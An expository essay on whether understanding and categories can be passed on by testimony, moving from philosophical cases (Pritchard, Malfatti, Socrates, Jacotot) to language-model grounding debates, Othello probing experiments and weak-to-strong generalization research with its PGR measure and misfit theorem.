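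A speaker can also know something and fail to pass it on. Graham borrows an example about Mary, who sometimes checks whether it is raining by looking out of the window and sometimes by consulting an astrological table. Today she looked out of the window, so she knows it is raining, and she tells you so on the phone. But she would have told you just as confidently if she had relied on the table. Graham concludes that you don't come to know that it is raining, because you could easily have been wrong in trusting her.

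Lackey concludes that the reliability of the speaker's words matters, not what the speaker believes. Graham thinks this isn't quite right, and that what counts is whether the listener, trusting as he did, could easily have gone wrong. Suppose a visitor to Chicago asks the way and happens to stop the only honest and competent person in a district full of liars. Her directions are reliable, but he was lucky to get them. These examples are far-fetched, and philosophers' intuitions about them differ. But they fit the case of the clerk, whose labels are useful because they depend on which mushrooms made people ill.

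### Why the house burned down

Stella's pupils may know that humans evolved from *Homo erectus* but have no idea how that could happen. Many philosophers think that telling people something can give them this kind of knowledge but not understanding. In *Understanding and Testimony*, Hazlett calls these philosophers pessimists and their opponents optimists.

Duncan Pritchard gives the pessimists a good example. In it, his house has burned down, and when his young son asks why, Pritchard tells him that faulty wiring caused the fire. The boy now knows why the house burned down, in the sense that he can give the right answer if asked. But he doesn't understand why it burned down, because he has no idea how wiring could start a fire.

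Alison Hills makes the same point about ethics. In her example, Eleanor has always enjoyed eating meat but begins to have doubts about it. Instead of thinking them through, she asks a trustworthy friend, who tells her that eating meat is wrong. Hills allows that Eleanor may now know that it is wrong, but Eleanor still can't explain why, or work out whether the same goes for eggs. Hills thinks that understanding why something is so involves abilities like these, and that nobody acquires an ability by taking another person's word. Linda Zagzebski similarly holds that a good teacher can at most "recreate the conditions that produce understanding" and hope that the student comes to understand.

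The optimists begin with easier cases. In *Testifying Understanding* (2015), Boyd argues that people can get understanding directly from testimony when the subject is easy to understand, either for everyone or for a listener with the right background. In one example, a baseball pitcher deliberately throws four balls out of the batter's reach, which lets the batter walk to first base. A spectator asks why anyone would give an opponent a free base. Her friend explains that this batter is extremely good and the next one is poor, so the walk makes the runner on third base less likely to score. If the spectator knows the rules, this explanation is enough for her to understand the pitcher's choice.

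Pritchard's own sentence illustrates this. If he had said "faulty wiring" to an electrician, she would have understood at once. A pessimist can answer that the electrician did the work herself, only very quickly. That is true, but she also had to interpret the sentence to know that the wiring was faulty, and nobody concludes that she didn't learn it from him. The later paper *On Understanding and Testimony* accepts Boyd's argument for cases that are easy for the listener.

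Longer explanations can also build the background that a listener needs. Greco (2018), in *Education and the Transmission of Understanding*, follows Aristotle in treating understanding as systematic knowledge of causes, or more broadly of how things depend on one another. A course of lectures can supply such knowledge piece by piece. Greco thinks that pessimists confuse this with training students to find things out for themselves, which good teachers also do. Chemistry students, for example, do experiments to learn how to run them, since they could read the results in a book.

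The market inspector who sorts mushrooms by their gills, ring and cup could benefit from a lecture of this sort. A toxicologist tells him that the death cap's poison stops liver cells from making the proteins they need, and that heat doesn't break it down. He has gained understanding by listening if he can now explain why a long simmer won't make a death cap safe to eat, but not if he can only repeat what he was told. The toxicologist's words are the same in both cases, so the pessimists are right that telling doesn't guarantee understanding. But it doesn't guarantee knowledge either, since a listener may not follow or believe what is said.

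### A teacher who rejects her own explanation

Boyd assumes that the speaker has the understanding she passes on, so his argument leaves open whether a teacher who lacks it could do the same. Malfatti (2019), in *Can Testimony Generate Understanding?*, argues that she could. Her example is Lilith, a science teacher who believes that global warming is a natural process that will reverse by itself. When the head of her school asks her to give a seminar on climate change, Lilith reads the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, follows the reasoning, and explains to her students in detail how greenhouse gases from human activity heat the planet.

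Malfatti distinguishes understanding a theory from understanding what the theory is about. Understanding a theory includes knowing how its claims fit together, drawing the right conclusions from them and using them to make predictions. None of this requires believing the theory. Historians understand Ptolemy's astronomy, in which the planets move on circles upon circles, without believing it. Lilith understands climate science in this way, but because she rejects it, she doesn't understand why the earth is getting warmer. Her students accept the theory, and if they follow her explanation, they gain an understanding of the warming that she lacks.

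Malfatti seems to be right that Lilith lacks the understanding her students have. One might object that she does understand the warming and is merely being stubborn, since she could answer any question in the examination, but her explanations go wrong as soon as she speaks for herself. If someone asked her over dinner what would happen if people stopped burning coal and oil, she would say it would make no difference.

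Still, Lilith, like Stella, lacks only acceptance of the theory. Suppose she falls ill and a substitute who has never understood the subject reads her notes aloud. Some students may understand, as they might from a book. But if one of them thinks that the hole in the ozone layer is letting the heat in, the substitute, who has only Lilith's words, won't notice the mistake. Lilith would notice and could correct it because she understands the theory.

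### Socrates as midwife

Socrates claims to teach with much less than Lilith has. In Plato's *Theaetetus*, written about 369 BC, he tells the young mathematician Theaetetus that he is a midwife like his mother, but attends men in labour with ideas. He says that he has no wisdom himself and that his companions learn nothing from him, though many of them make astonishing progress. His skill lies in testing whether a young man's idea is real or a phantom.

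Socrates himself brings up a flaw in the comparison. He says midwives are women who have had children and are now too old to have more, because nobody can master a skill without experience of what it deals with. By that rule, a man who has never given birth to any wisdom shouldn't be able to tell good ideas from bad ones.

In the dialogue, Socrates tests each definition of knowledge that Theaetetus proposes. Theaetetus first suggests that knowledge is perception. Socrates points out, among other objections, that a man who looks at something and then shuts his eyes still knows what he saw, although he no longer perceives it. Theaetetus then suggests that knowledge is true judgment. Socrates replies that a clever lawyer can persuade jurors of the truth about a robbery that only an eyewitness could know about, so that they judge correctly without knowing. A third attempt, that knowledge is true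 judgment with an account, also fails, and Socrates declares all three ideas not worth rearing.

Socrates can reject a definition with only a counterexample that his pupil accepts. He can't say what knowledge is, but he can tell that the eyewitness has it and the jurors don't. So he has the category, at least in clear cases, and lacks only its description. He is like the grandmother who sorts mushrooms perfectly but can't explain how.

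Theaetetus doesn't gain a definition either. Socrates tells him he will be gentler company for not imagining that he knows what he doesn't. This awareness of his ignorance is worth having, and a teacher can supply it without knowing the answer, but it is much less than the astonishing progress Socrates promised.

The better example of a pupil going beyond his lesson comes earlier in the dialogue and doesn't involve Socrates. Theaetetus's teacher Theodorus had been showing his students that the side of a square of three square feet can't be measured exactly in feet or in any fraction of a foot. He did the same for five square feet and so on, one case at a time, and stopped at seventeen. Theaetetus and a friend noticed that the cases seemed to go on without end, and worked out for themselves a single description that covered all of them.

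### A French class in Louvain

In *The Ignorant Schoolmaster* (1987), the philosopher Jacques Rancière tells the story of Joseph Jacotot, an exiled French teacher who took up a post at the University of Louvain in 1818. Many of the students who wanted to attend his lectures knew no French, and he knew no Flemish. He had them given copies of a new bilingual edition of Fénelon's novel *Télémaque* and asked them, through an interpreter, to learn the French text with the help of the translation. They were to repeat what they had learned over and over, and to read the rest well enough to say what was in it. He then asked them to write in French what they thought of the book. He expected dreadful mistakes, or nothing at all, but found that they wrote about as well as many French people would have.

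Jacotot concluded that students don't need explanations, and later that a person can teach what he doesn't know. He then taught painting and piano, though he was bad at both. Rancière goes further, concluding from Jacotot's example that all people have equal intelligence and that a master who explains things teaches his pupils that they can't manage without him.

Students could learn from the book most of what a French teacher normally teaches. It opens with the goddess Calypso, who can't be consoled after Ulysses has left. The names are nearly the same in both languages, so a student can find them on each page and then work out which of the words between them has to do with leaving and which with consoling. When one of these words turns up again, the student can check the guess against the new sentence. Jacotot could stay silent because Fénelon's knowledge of French and the translator's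 knowledge of both languages were already on the page. Around 1990, researchers at IBM showed that printed translations contain this information by writing a program that learned from the records of the Canadian parliament which French and English words go together.

The students got the rest of the meaning from their first language. They already understood what it is to leave someone and to grieve, and only had to learn the French words for these things. Harnad's learner had only a Chinese dictionary, whereas each French sentence in *Télémaque* came with a translation that the students could read. They learned thousands of new words this way but probably few new concepts. University students of the time had usually learned Latin as well, which would have helped them with French.

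Jacotot's contribution was to make his students pay attention. Rancière says he imposed his will on them and left their intelligence to deal with the book. A teacher can do this, up to a point, without knowing the subject. Rancière describes how a parent who can't read might teach a child to read. They both know a prayer by heart and have a printed copy of it. The parent can ask which word is "Father", where else it appears, and how the child can tell. The parent can't check every answer, but can see whether the child has looked and whether the answers agree with one another. The prayer they know by heart has the same role as the Flemish half of the novel.

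In Louvain, however, Jacotot knew the subject. French was his native language, so he could judge the essays, and the students knew he could. He lacked a way to explain the language to them. The story is some evidence that students can learn a language from a good bilingual text without explanations, but not that they could have done so from a teacher who knew no French. The lessons in painting and piano would be evidence that students can learn from a teacher who doesn't know the subject, but they are much less well documented.

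The evidence from Louvain is also thin. It comes mainly from Jacotot and his followers, who were promoting a method, and Rancière, who retells it, is a philosopher who admires them. He reports no test of how much French the students knew at the start, and no comparison with a class that had an ordinary teacher. Louvain belonged to France from 1795 to 1814, and French had been the language of government for most of the students' lives, so some of them may have known more of it than they admitted.

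## Language models trained on other people's words

Jacotot's students could learn French from a novel because it came with a translation into a language they already spoke. A large language model starts without any language, as a neural network with random connections, and learns mostly from text. A program splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each as a vector, a long list of numbers. The network predicts the next token, and training adjusts its connections to make the actual next token more probable. After a vast number of these adjustments, the model can explain in good English how a death cap differs from a paddy straw mushroom.

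A language model's teachers are the millions of people who wrote its training text. Most of them had the categories they wrote about, though few were trying to teach. Philosophers disagree about whether a term like "death cap" means anything to the model or only to its readers.

### An octopus on the cable

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller gave the best-known argument that text alone isn't enough to learn meaning in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020). In their thought experiment, two English speakers are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater telegraph cable. An octopus that knows no English but is very good at statistics taps the cable and learns which signals tend to follow which. It then cuts the cable and answers one of the islanders itself.

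The small talk goes well. Then she invents a coconut catapult, sends instructions for building one and asks how it turned out. The octopus has never connected the word "coconut" with a coconut. Later a bear attacks her, and she asks how to defend herself with a couple of sticks. Bender and Koller think the octopus would have nothing useful to say.

Bender and Koller define meaning as a set of pairs, M ⊆ E × I, where E contains expressions and I contains what people intend to communicate with them. Understanding an expression means finding what the speaker intends to communicate with it. The octopus in their thought experiment receives only expressions, so they conclude that it can't learn how expressions and intentions are paired.

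The prediction about the catapult hasn't held up. Coelho Mollo and Millière pointed out in 2023 that language models often give plausible answers to such questions, and they retell the story with an octopus that the islanders may never detect. A model's training text contains far more than two people's messages. It includes recipes, field guides and reports of what happened to people who ate the wrong thing. The clerk who labels mushrooms from medical records relies on such reports, which vary with the mushrooms whether or not the reader has ever seen one.

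The argument now rests only on the intuition that even perfect answers would mean nothing to the octopus. People who reject the Chinese room argument will probably reject this intuition too.

*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) separates two complaints that critics often treat as one. The first is that a model's words have no connection to things in the world, and the second is that a model has no intention to communicate. The second could be true even if the first is false. A man who mutters "coconut" in his sleep isn't trying to tell anyone anything, but the word still refers to coconuts.

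### Harnad's surprise at ChatGPT

Harnad denies that ChatGPT understands what it writes, but in *Language Writ Large*, much of which is a conversation with GPT-4, he admits he is surprised by how much it can do. He suggests that language on this scale contains "benign biases", regularities that help a model do better than anyone had reason to expect.

One of these comes from the way sentences are built. The shape of the word "zebra" is arbitrary, but the sentence "a zebra is a horse with stripes" is not arbitrary in the same way, because its parts are related much as the parts of the fact it states are. With enough such sentences, the relations among the words start to resemble the relations among the things they name.

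Harnad still thinks that a girl who can recognize horses and stripes can ground the word "zebra" when told that a zebra is a horse with stripes, but a language model can't. The words "horse" and "stripes" have no grounding for the model, so they can't give any to "zebra".

The missing part may be small, though, if a few hundred grounded words are in principle enough to define the rest of a learner's dictionary. A model has already learned a great many relations among words from its text.

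In 2022, Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick tested whether language models that were shown what a word such as "left" meant in a simple grid world could work out related words such as "right". They drew the grids in typed characters and gave the models a few examples. The smaller models did poorly, but the largest, a version of GPT-3, got several words right that were not in the examples. Because the grids were text, the experiment did not test whether models can connect words to real objects. But it suggests that a model can learn roughly how words relate to each other before anyone shows it what they refer to, much as blind people can know which colours are alike.

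### Words with a history

Mandelkern and Linzen's *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (2023) starts from the same philosophical tradition as Putnam's elm example. If Putnam could talk about elms without being able to recognize one, then a model's inability to recognize elms doesn't by itself prevent its word "elm" from referring to them.

Putnam also imagined an ant whose path in the sand happens to look like a drawing of Winston Churchill. The ant hasn't drawn Churchill, because nothing connects its path with him. If ants happened to trace the words "the elms are dying", the words wouldn't be about elms either. But a language model is trained on text whose history leads back to people who used "elm" for elms, and Mandelkern and Linzen argue that this may be enough for the model's words to refer.

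This argument is convincing about the words but less informative about the model. A photocopy of the label "poisonous" also has the right history and still means poisonous, but nobody concludes that it means anything to the photocopier. Putnam intended to use "elm" as other people do, and it is unclear whether a model intends anything. So the argument may show that a model's sentences are about elms without answering Harnad's question, which was whether the word means something to the system that uses it.

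### What fine-tuning selects for

Coelho Mollo and Millière try to answer Harnad's question by looking at a language model's internal states. They ask only whether a state inside a model can be about something other than text, whether or not anyone interprets it. They don't claim that models understand language or have minds. Their paper appeared as a preprint in April 2023 and in a journal in February 2026.

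In the published version, Coelho Mollo and Millière set two conditions, taken from theories of content by selection such as Millikan's. The state must carry information about the thing, and a history of selection must have given it the function of carrying that information.

Coelho Mollo and Millière think the first condition is easy to meet. People's dealings with the world shape what they write, so text carries information about the world, and a model trained on the text picks up some of it. To the objection that this route is indirect, they reply that most people learn about quarks and ancient cities indirectly too. They concede that a model, unlike any person, depends completely on such routes.

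The second condition is harder to meet. Training selects a network for predicting tokens, so perhaps its states have only the function of tracking patterns in text. The 2023 preprint's main answer was reinforcement learning from human feedback, a later stage of training in which people compare a model's answers and the model is adjusted to give more of the kind they prefer. But the preprint already allowed, as *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) notes, that some models could meet the condition without this stage in limited domains.

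Suppose a network has a state that becomes active when a conversation turns to death caps. The first stage of training kept this state because it helped predict words such as "gills". In the later stage, people reject answers that recommend frying death caps, and training strengthens the link between the state and a warning. Whether the warning is correct depends on what death caps do to the liver. On this account, the state has acquired the function of carrying information about death caps, and it misrepresents if a description of a paddy straw mushroom activates it.

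The argument's weak point is that the people who compare the answers don't eat the mushrooms. They prefer answers they believe, and if they all wrongly think some mushroom is safe, training will favour states that match that belief. The girl whose grandmother praises her for refusing death caps has the same problem. The argument works better where the reward doesn't depend on opinion, as when a model is rewarded for writing a program that passes its tests.

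Coelho Mollo and Millière also claim that a camera or a robot body is neither necessary nor sufficient for grounding. In the 2023 version, they use this against Harnad, arguing that connecting the word "horse" with a stored image of a horse only connects one representation with another. That isn't quite fair to him. His networks respond to light from actual horses, and feedback keeps the features that work, so they seem to meet both conditions for grounding. But someone could attach a camera to a model without giving it anything of the kind.

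In a published reply to the paper, *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, Cojocariu (2026) agrees that a connection to things in the world is the only kind of grounding at issue, but treats it as something living organisms achieve. This view resembles Di Paolo's doubt about robots that have no life to lose. It would rule out grounding in language models however they were trained, so it doesn't depend on text or teachers.

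### Getting round the problem

Floridi, who set out the zero semantic commitment condition with Taddeo in 2005, returned to the subject with Yiyang Jia and Fernando Tohmé in *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (December 2025). They compare two ways of finding something out. A person can read what others have written and interpret it, or she can ask a model a question and interpret its answer.

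Let h be her situation, including what she knows and wants to know. P_human(h) is the set of propositions that an ideally competent person in that situation could draw from reliable sources, and P_AI(h) is the set that she gets from the model's output. The model's answer is sound if

P_AI(h) ⊆ P_human(h).

Anything in the first set but not in the second is a hallucination.

Their treatment of ambiguous questions shows how little a model may have to go on. Suppose that a gatherer near Tbilisi and a gatherer near Atlanta both ask whether a white mushroom with a ring is safe, in exactly the same words. They have different lookalikes to worry about, but the model receives the same prompt c′. To be safe, its answer has to come from the propositions that hold for everyone who might have sent that prompt:

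⋂ P_human(h), over every h that leads to the prompt c′.

A friend standing next to one of the gatherers could look in the basket.

Floridi, Jia and Tohmé conclude that language models circumvent the grounding problem, rather than solve it, by using content that people have already grounded. In their diagram, an arrow for experience runs directly from people to the world, but the model's route has none.

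This account of where the meanings came from is hard to dispute, and Coelho Mollo and Millière would accept most of it. The disagreement is about whether a meaning acquired this way can belong to the model. Floridi and his co-authors say it can't, because the model lacks unmediated access to the world. But most people have no unmediated access to uranium and can still think about it. Harnad offers a better version of the objection, which is that a person's indirect knowledge rests on some direct experience, while the model's rests on none. It is still an open question why all of that experience has to be in the same head as the knowledge.

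The framework also makes human knowledge the limit. A model's true conclusion would count as a hallucination if no person could have drawn it from the sources, and Floridi, Jia and Tohmé acknowledge that a hallucination in their sense can happen to be true. Whether a model can go beyond the people whose words it was trained on therefore depends on how much the framework's ideal person is supposed to have read.

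### How much a flower smells

Philosophers disagree about what models' words mean, but psychologists have measured how closely models and people agree when they rate words. *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compared model and human ratings of about 4,442 words. The human ratings came from two public collections. In the Glasgow Norms, 829 people rated words on seven dimensions, such as how pleasant or how easy to imagine something is. In the Lancaster Norms, 3,500 people rated how much they experience something through each of six senses, including sensations from inside the body, and through actions of five body parts. For example, they rated how much they experience "flower" by smelling.

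Xu and colleagues gave each of four models nearly the same instructions as the human raters, four times. GPT-3.5 and PaLM had trained only on text, while GPT-4 and Gemini had also trained on images. On most of the Glasgow dimensions, the models' average ratings correlated above 0.5 with people's. The correlations were significantly weaker for the senses and actions.

The researchers also compared each run of a model with individual people, and people with one another. The table shows on how many dimensions they found no evidence that the model agreed with individual people less than people agreed with one another.

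| Model | Trained on images | Glasgow dimensions (of 7) | Senses (of 6) | Actions (of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Yes | 7 | 4 | 2 |
| GPT-3.5 | No | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini | Yes | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| PaLM | No | 2 | 0 | 0 |

Images seem to have helped, though Gemini's zeros show that they weren't enough. Xu and colleagues measured how strongly each dimension correlates with vision in the human ratings. The correlation is 0.69 for how easy something is to imagine and about zero for taste. GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 most in the dimensions most strongly correlated with vision, and the strength of that correlation accounted for about 70% of the variation in improvement. For Gemini and PaLM, it accounted for 26%.

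The companies changed more than the images between models, and they publish little about their training. A general improvement wouldn't obviously favour vision, though, so the pattern is some evidence that the images mattered. GPT-4 also agreed with people about touch more than people agreed with one another, although nobody had trained it on touch. This may be because people can often touch the things they can see.

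When Xu and colleagues compared whole patterns of similarity, such as whether "pasta" is closer to "noodles" than to "roses", the two OpenAI models did almost as well on the senses as on the Glasgow dimensions, but still much worse on actions. The Google models did badly on both. Xu and colleagues suggest that this may be because people rarely write down which parts of the body they use, or because knowledge of actions depends more on having a body. These models are now several generations old, so the results don't show how well current ones would do.

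### What agreement with people shows

A model that matches people's ratings has learned the relations that those ratings measure from its training data. This is more than many critics expected, but a rating of how much people smell flowers is still a number assigned to a word. A woman born without a sense of smell could give good ratings after years of listening to other people.

The ratings are also easy to improve without giving the model any senses. Researchers have substantially improved a model's estimates of the age at which people learn words by fine-tuning it on 2,000 human ratings. The same method might well raise a model's score for smell without making it any better at smelling. Some models may also have trained on the published norms, though the poor results for actions suggest that they hadn't memorized the norms.

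Disagreement between models and people can also be misleading, because it may depend on how researchers ask. In another comparison, models responded to words without being asked about particular dimensions. No model's responses correlated above 0.37 with people's, whereas people's responses correlated above 0.9 with one another. When the researchers asked for ratings directly, the models came closer to people, and larger models came closer than smaller ones. They also found features inside the networks that corresponded to sensorimotor and social aspects of words. So the networks held some of this information but didn't use it as people do unless the researchers asked for it.

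Having a category means being able to sort the things themselves, which none of these experiments tests. A model that takes only text can sort descriptions of mushrooms. If a gatherer describes the gills, ring and cup, it can warn her, but she has to examine the mushroom herself. A model that also takes images can try to sort photographs, so showing it photographs of death caps and their lookalikes would test whether it has the category "death cap".

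### A board that nobody described

Board games give researchers a simpler way to test whether a network trained on sequences of symbols represents what the symbols are about. In 2022, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network on lists of moves in Othello, a game in which two players place black and white discs on a board of 64 squares and turn over each other's discs. The network received only the names of the squares played, in order. Its training data did not include the rules or any description of the board.

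The network learned to predict legal moves almost perfectly. Li and colleagues then trained smaller networks, called probes, to work out from its activity what was on each square. The probes misjudged 1.7% of the squares, compared with 26.2% when the larger network hadn't been trained. Because a probe might work out part of the board itself, the researchers also changed the larger network's activity as if one disc had been flipped. The network's predictions then changed to fit the altered board, which suggests that it was using the information about the board. Coelho Mollo and Millière's more tentative claim, that prediction alone can sometimes ground a state, requires the network to use that information.

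A later experiment in Copenhagen supports the result. All seven language models tested formed representations of the board's layout from moves alone, whether or not they had first trained on ordinary text, according to The Decoder's *New Othello experiment supports the world model hypothesis for large language models*. In *What if Othello-Playing Language Models Could See?*, Chen, Yuan and colleagues found that images still help. Their model, trained on both moves and images of the board, predicted moves better than models trained on only one kind of input, and irrelevant changes to the input disturbed its internal representations less.

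A list of Othello moves completely determines the position, so the network's data contained everything it needed. But no number of field guides determines exactly how a death cap smells, and a network trained on text can't recover details that the text doesn't determine.

Neel Nanda and colleagues showed in 2023 that the board is much easier to read from Li's network when discs are labelled as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, instead of as black or white. The games came mostly from a program that picked legal moves at random, and people normally describe a position by colour, but the network learned a different division that suited its task better. Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that language models may likewise track features of the world that don't match human concepts, even though people wrote their training data.

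### What no single author knew

A model trained on texts by many authors might combine what they knew, just as the granddaughter combined what her grandmother knew about cups with the doctor's warning.

People have found such connections by reading. In 1986 the information scientist Don Swanson noticed that some medical articles reported that fish oil makes blood less viscous, while others reported that people with Raynaud's syndrome, whose fingers go white and numb in the cold, have unusually viscous blood. He found no article that connected the two findings. He proposed fish oil as a treatment, and a small trial later gave some support to his proposal.

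In 2019, Vahe Tshitoyan and colleagues used a computer to look for connections of this sort. They trained a simpler relative of a language model, which gives each word a vector according to the words that appear near it, on 3.3 million abstracts, mostly from materials science. Then they looked for materials that no abstract had linked with the word "thermoelectric", which describes materials that turn heat into electricity, but whose vectors were close to that word's vector. A material's vector could be close without such a link if the material appeared near words for crystal structures or electrical properties that other authors had connected with thermoelectrics.

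To test the method, they repeated it using only abstracts published before a given year. The top fifty materials were on average eight times as likely as random materials from the same texts to be studied as thermoelectrics over the next five years. This measures what scientists chose to study, not what works, and the same literature shaped both the vectors and the scientists' choices. Still, the method picked out candidates that no author had yet written about as thermoelectrics.

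Johannes Treutlein and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned language models on documents that each gave the distance between a known city and an unnamed one, which appeared only as a code number. The models could then say that the unnamed city was Paris and answer other questions about it. No single distance identifies Paris, so the models had to combine information from many documents. Treutlein and colleagues found that this kind of inference was unreliable, especially in smaller models, which is consistent with how Abreu and colleagues' models struggled to combine two experts' facts.

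These results count against the premise that a teacher must have a category to supply it. The materials abstracts contained the parts of a classification that none of their writers had made. The gain was limited, though. "Thermoelectric" was already an established category, and the vectors only suggested new members for it. Treutlein's models already had plenty of information about Paris and only had to connect it with a code number.

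Even when a model's text suggests a new grouping, it may not show whether the grouping is right. Someone can check a guess about Paris with a map, but they have to make and measure a sample to find out whether a material turns heat into useful amounts of electricity.

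## Training an AI system that is more capable than its supervisor

Companies usually finish training a language model by using people's judgements of its answers. This works as long as people can tell good answers from bad ones. If a model wrote a million lines of complicated code, nobody could reliably tell whether it was safe to run, so many of the "safe" and "dangerous" labels people gave such code would be guesses. Whether a model can learn a category from a supervisor who understands it poorly or not at all is therefore a practical question.

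*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov et al., 2023) studies this problem experimentally, using a small model in place of the human supervisor. The small model labels examples, and a much larger model learns from those labels. The researchers know the right answers, so they can check whether the larger model does better than the small one.

### A small model as the teacher

The experiment has three steps:

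1. Fine-tune a small pretrained model on correct labels. Its accuracy is the weak score. It then labels a new set of examples, mistakes included.
2. Fine-tune a large pretrained model on the small model's labels. Its accuracy is the weak-to-strong score.
3. Fine-tune another copy of the large model on correct labels. Its accuracy is the ceiling score.

Burns and colleagues then calculate the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

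PGR = (weak-to-strong score − weak score) / (ceiling score − weak score).

Suppose the small model classifies 70% of mushrooms correctly, the large model trained on its labels classifies 82% correctly, and the large model trained on correct labels classifies 90% correctly. The PGR is (82 − 70)/(90 − 70) = 0.6. A student that only matched its teacher would score 0, and one that matched the model trained on correct labels would score 1. A student with a PGR of 1 can still make mistakes, because the model trained on correct labels may itself have low accuracy.

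The models belonged to the GPT-4 family, and the largest had used about ten million times as much computing power in pretraining as the smallest. Burns and colleagues gave them 22 language tasks with yes-or-no answers, chess puzzles in which they had to find the best move, and the task of predicting which of several chatbot answers a person would prefer. Companies use models that predict these preferences, called reward models, to train chatbots.

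| Task | PGR from fine-tuning alone | What improved it |
|---|---|---|
| Language tasks | Above 0.2 even with very weak teachers, often above 0.5 for the largest students | Rewarding the student for confidence in its own answers |
| Chess puzzles | Near 0 with the smallest teachers, up to about 0.4 or more when teacher and student were close in size | Going through models of intermediate size |
| Reward modelling | Usually about 0.1, almost never above 0.2 | First training the student on the chatbot's answers without the preferences |

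OpenAI's *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2023) reports that strong "student" models trained on labels from weaker "teacher" models nearly always outperformed their teachers. A student could be right even about hard problems that its teacher got wrong. The results were worst for reward modelling, the task closest to how companies train chatbots, and Burns and colleagues could not explain why the language tasks went so much better. They conclude that training on human feedback will probably work badly for models far beyond human ability unless the method improves.

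The most successful improvement on the language tasks was a change to the loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) describes its parts. If f(x) is the student's prediction for an example, f_w(x) the teacher's label, and f̂(x) the student's own prediction rounded to a definite yes or no, the loss is

(1 − α) · CE(f(x), f_w(x)) + α · CE(f(x), f̂(x)),

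where CE is cross-entropy, a standard measure of how far a prediction is from a target, and α sets how much the student's own opinion counts. Suppose the teacher gives a fungus a 20% chance of being poisonous, the student leans towards "poisonous", and α is 0.75. Training then pushes the student towards 0.25 × 0.2 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.8, not towards 0.2. With the smallest teacher and the largest student, this raised the median PGR from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8. It made smaller students slightly worse, as one might expect, because it strengthens a student's wrong opinions along with its right ones.

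In chess, the researchers put two models of intermediate size between the small teacher and the large student, and each model labelled puzzles for the next. This helped because the chess students learned well only from teachers not much weaker than themselves. Adding intermediate models made little difference on the language tasks and none on reward modelling.

### What the labels draw out

Burns and colleagues think the small model doesn't have to teach the large one anything new. A model that can write complicated code probably already represents whether code does what the user asked, so the labels only have to indicate which of its many representations the trainer wants. They call this eliciting what the model knows. It resembles Fodor's claim that experience triggers concepts a learner already has, except that here the concepts came from pretraining.

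Some of their results support this reading. Given just five correctly labelled examples and no fine-tuning, the largest models did about as well on many of the language tasks as models fine-tuned on a whole training set, and five examples are hardly enough to teach a category from scratch.

They also trained linear probes, which predict an answer from a weighted sum of the activity inside a model. Probes trained on correct labels were right 72% of the time on average, compared with 82% for a model fine-tuned on correct labels. Fine-tuning the model first on the small model's faulty labels made the right answers easier to find inside it, and a probe then trained on correct labels was right 78% of the time.

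The experiments may make elicitation look easier than it would be for knowledge that nobody has written down, because the models' pretraining text was full of people answering questions much like those in the tests. As a partial check, Burns and colleagues fine-tuned image models that had learned from unlabeled pictures, using labels from AlexNet, a much weaker image classifier from 2012. These student models did much better than AlexNet. So a student doesn't need to have seen people use a category, as long as it has learned something that makes the category easy to pick up.

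Most of the teachers in these experiments, though not the intermediate chess models, had learned from correct labels. They had the category but applied it badly, like the grandfather with failing eyesight, rather than lacking it, like the grandmother who has never heard of poisonous fungi.

### When disagreeing with the teacher helps

If training rewards the student for matching its teacher, it is strange that the student should end up more accurate. Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, prove that under certain conditions the student's failure to match the teacher is exactly what makes it better:

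student's error ≤ teacher's error − misfit.

Both errors are average squared differences from the truth. The misfit is the average squared difference between the student and the teacher after training.

Suppose two mushrooms each contain 5 milligrams of a toxin, and a teacher estimates 3 for one and 9 for the other because of an irrelevant difference in colour. The teacher's error is (2² + 4²)/2 = 10. The student doesn't represent that difference, so it has to give both mushrooms the same estimate, and the one closest to the teacher's estimates is 6. The misfit between student and teacher is (3² + 3²)/2 = 9. The student's error is 1, which is the teacher's error minus the misfit.

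The proof is short. Write y for the truth, w for the teacher's estimates and s for the student's. Then

E(y − w)² = E(y − s)² + E(s − w)² + 2E[(y − s)(s − w)].

The inequality follows if the last term is not negative. If it were negative, the student could get closer to the teacher's labels by moving its estimates slightly towards the truth. But the student has already found the estimates closest to those labels, so the term can't be negative.

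That step assumes that the student can move towards the truth. For this, the truth must be among the functions the student can learn, and those functions must form a convex set, meaning that any blend of two of them is also in the set. The set is convex if training adjusts only the last layer of a network, but generally not if it adjusts the whole network.

The first condition matters more. Suppose the mushrooms really contained 3 and 9 milligrams and the teacher was right about both. The student would still predict 6 for each and the misfit would still be 9, but all of it would be the student's error. When Charikar and colleagues swapped the strong and weak models in simulations, disagreement likewise measured how much accuracy the student had lost. A large disagreement is therefore a good sign only if there is already reason to trust the student's representation over the teacher's.

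Charikar and colleagues also predicted properties of molecules, such as solubility, with one large student model and several small teachers. The gain roughly matched the misfit. On one dataset, the teacher whose error minus misfit was smallest (0.90) produced the best student, but that student's error was 1.07, so the inequality held only approximately. Mulgund and Pabbaraju (2025), in *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss*, extend the theorem to classification. For students whose functions don't form a convex set, they blend several students and add an error term that shrinks as the number of students grows. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (2025) shows when such error terms vanish, but the ideal teacher in its analysis generally can't be computed.

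### Mistakes that are hard to copy

A different explanation, which doesn't require convexity, depends on where the teacher makes mistakes. *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) gives the example of a teacher that is just a simple keyword rule. It labels a review positive if it contains "incredible" and negative if it contains "horrible", and gives no label otherwise.

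A student that only counts words can reproduce this rule perfectly by using just those two words, but then it is useless for every other review. Lang and colleagues also trained a student on top of SentenceBERT, a network that gives sentences with similar meanings similar vectors. This student corrected some of the rule's mistakes and did reasonably well on reviews that contained neither word.

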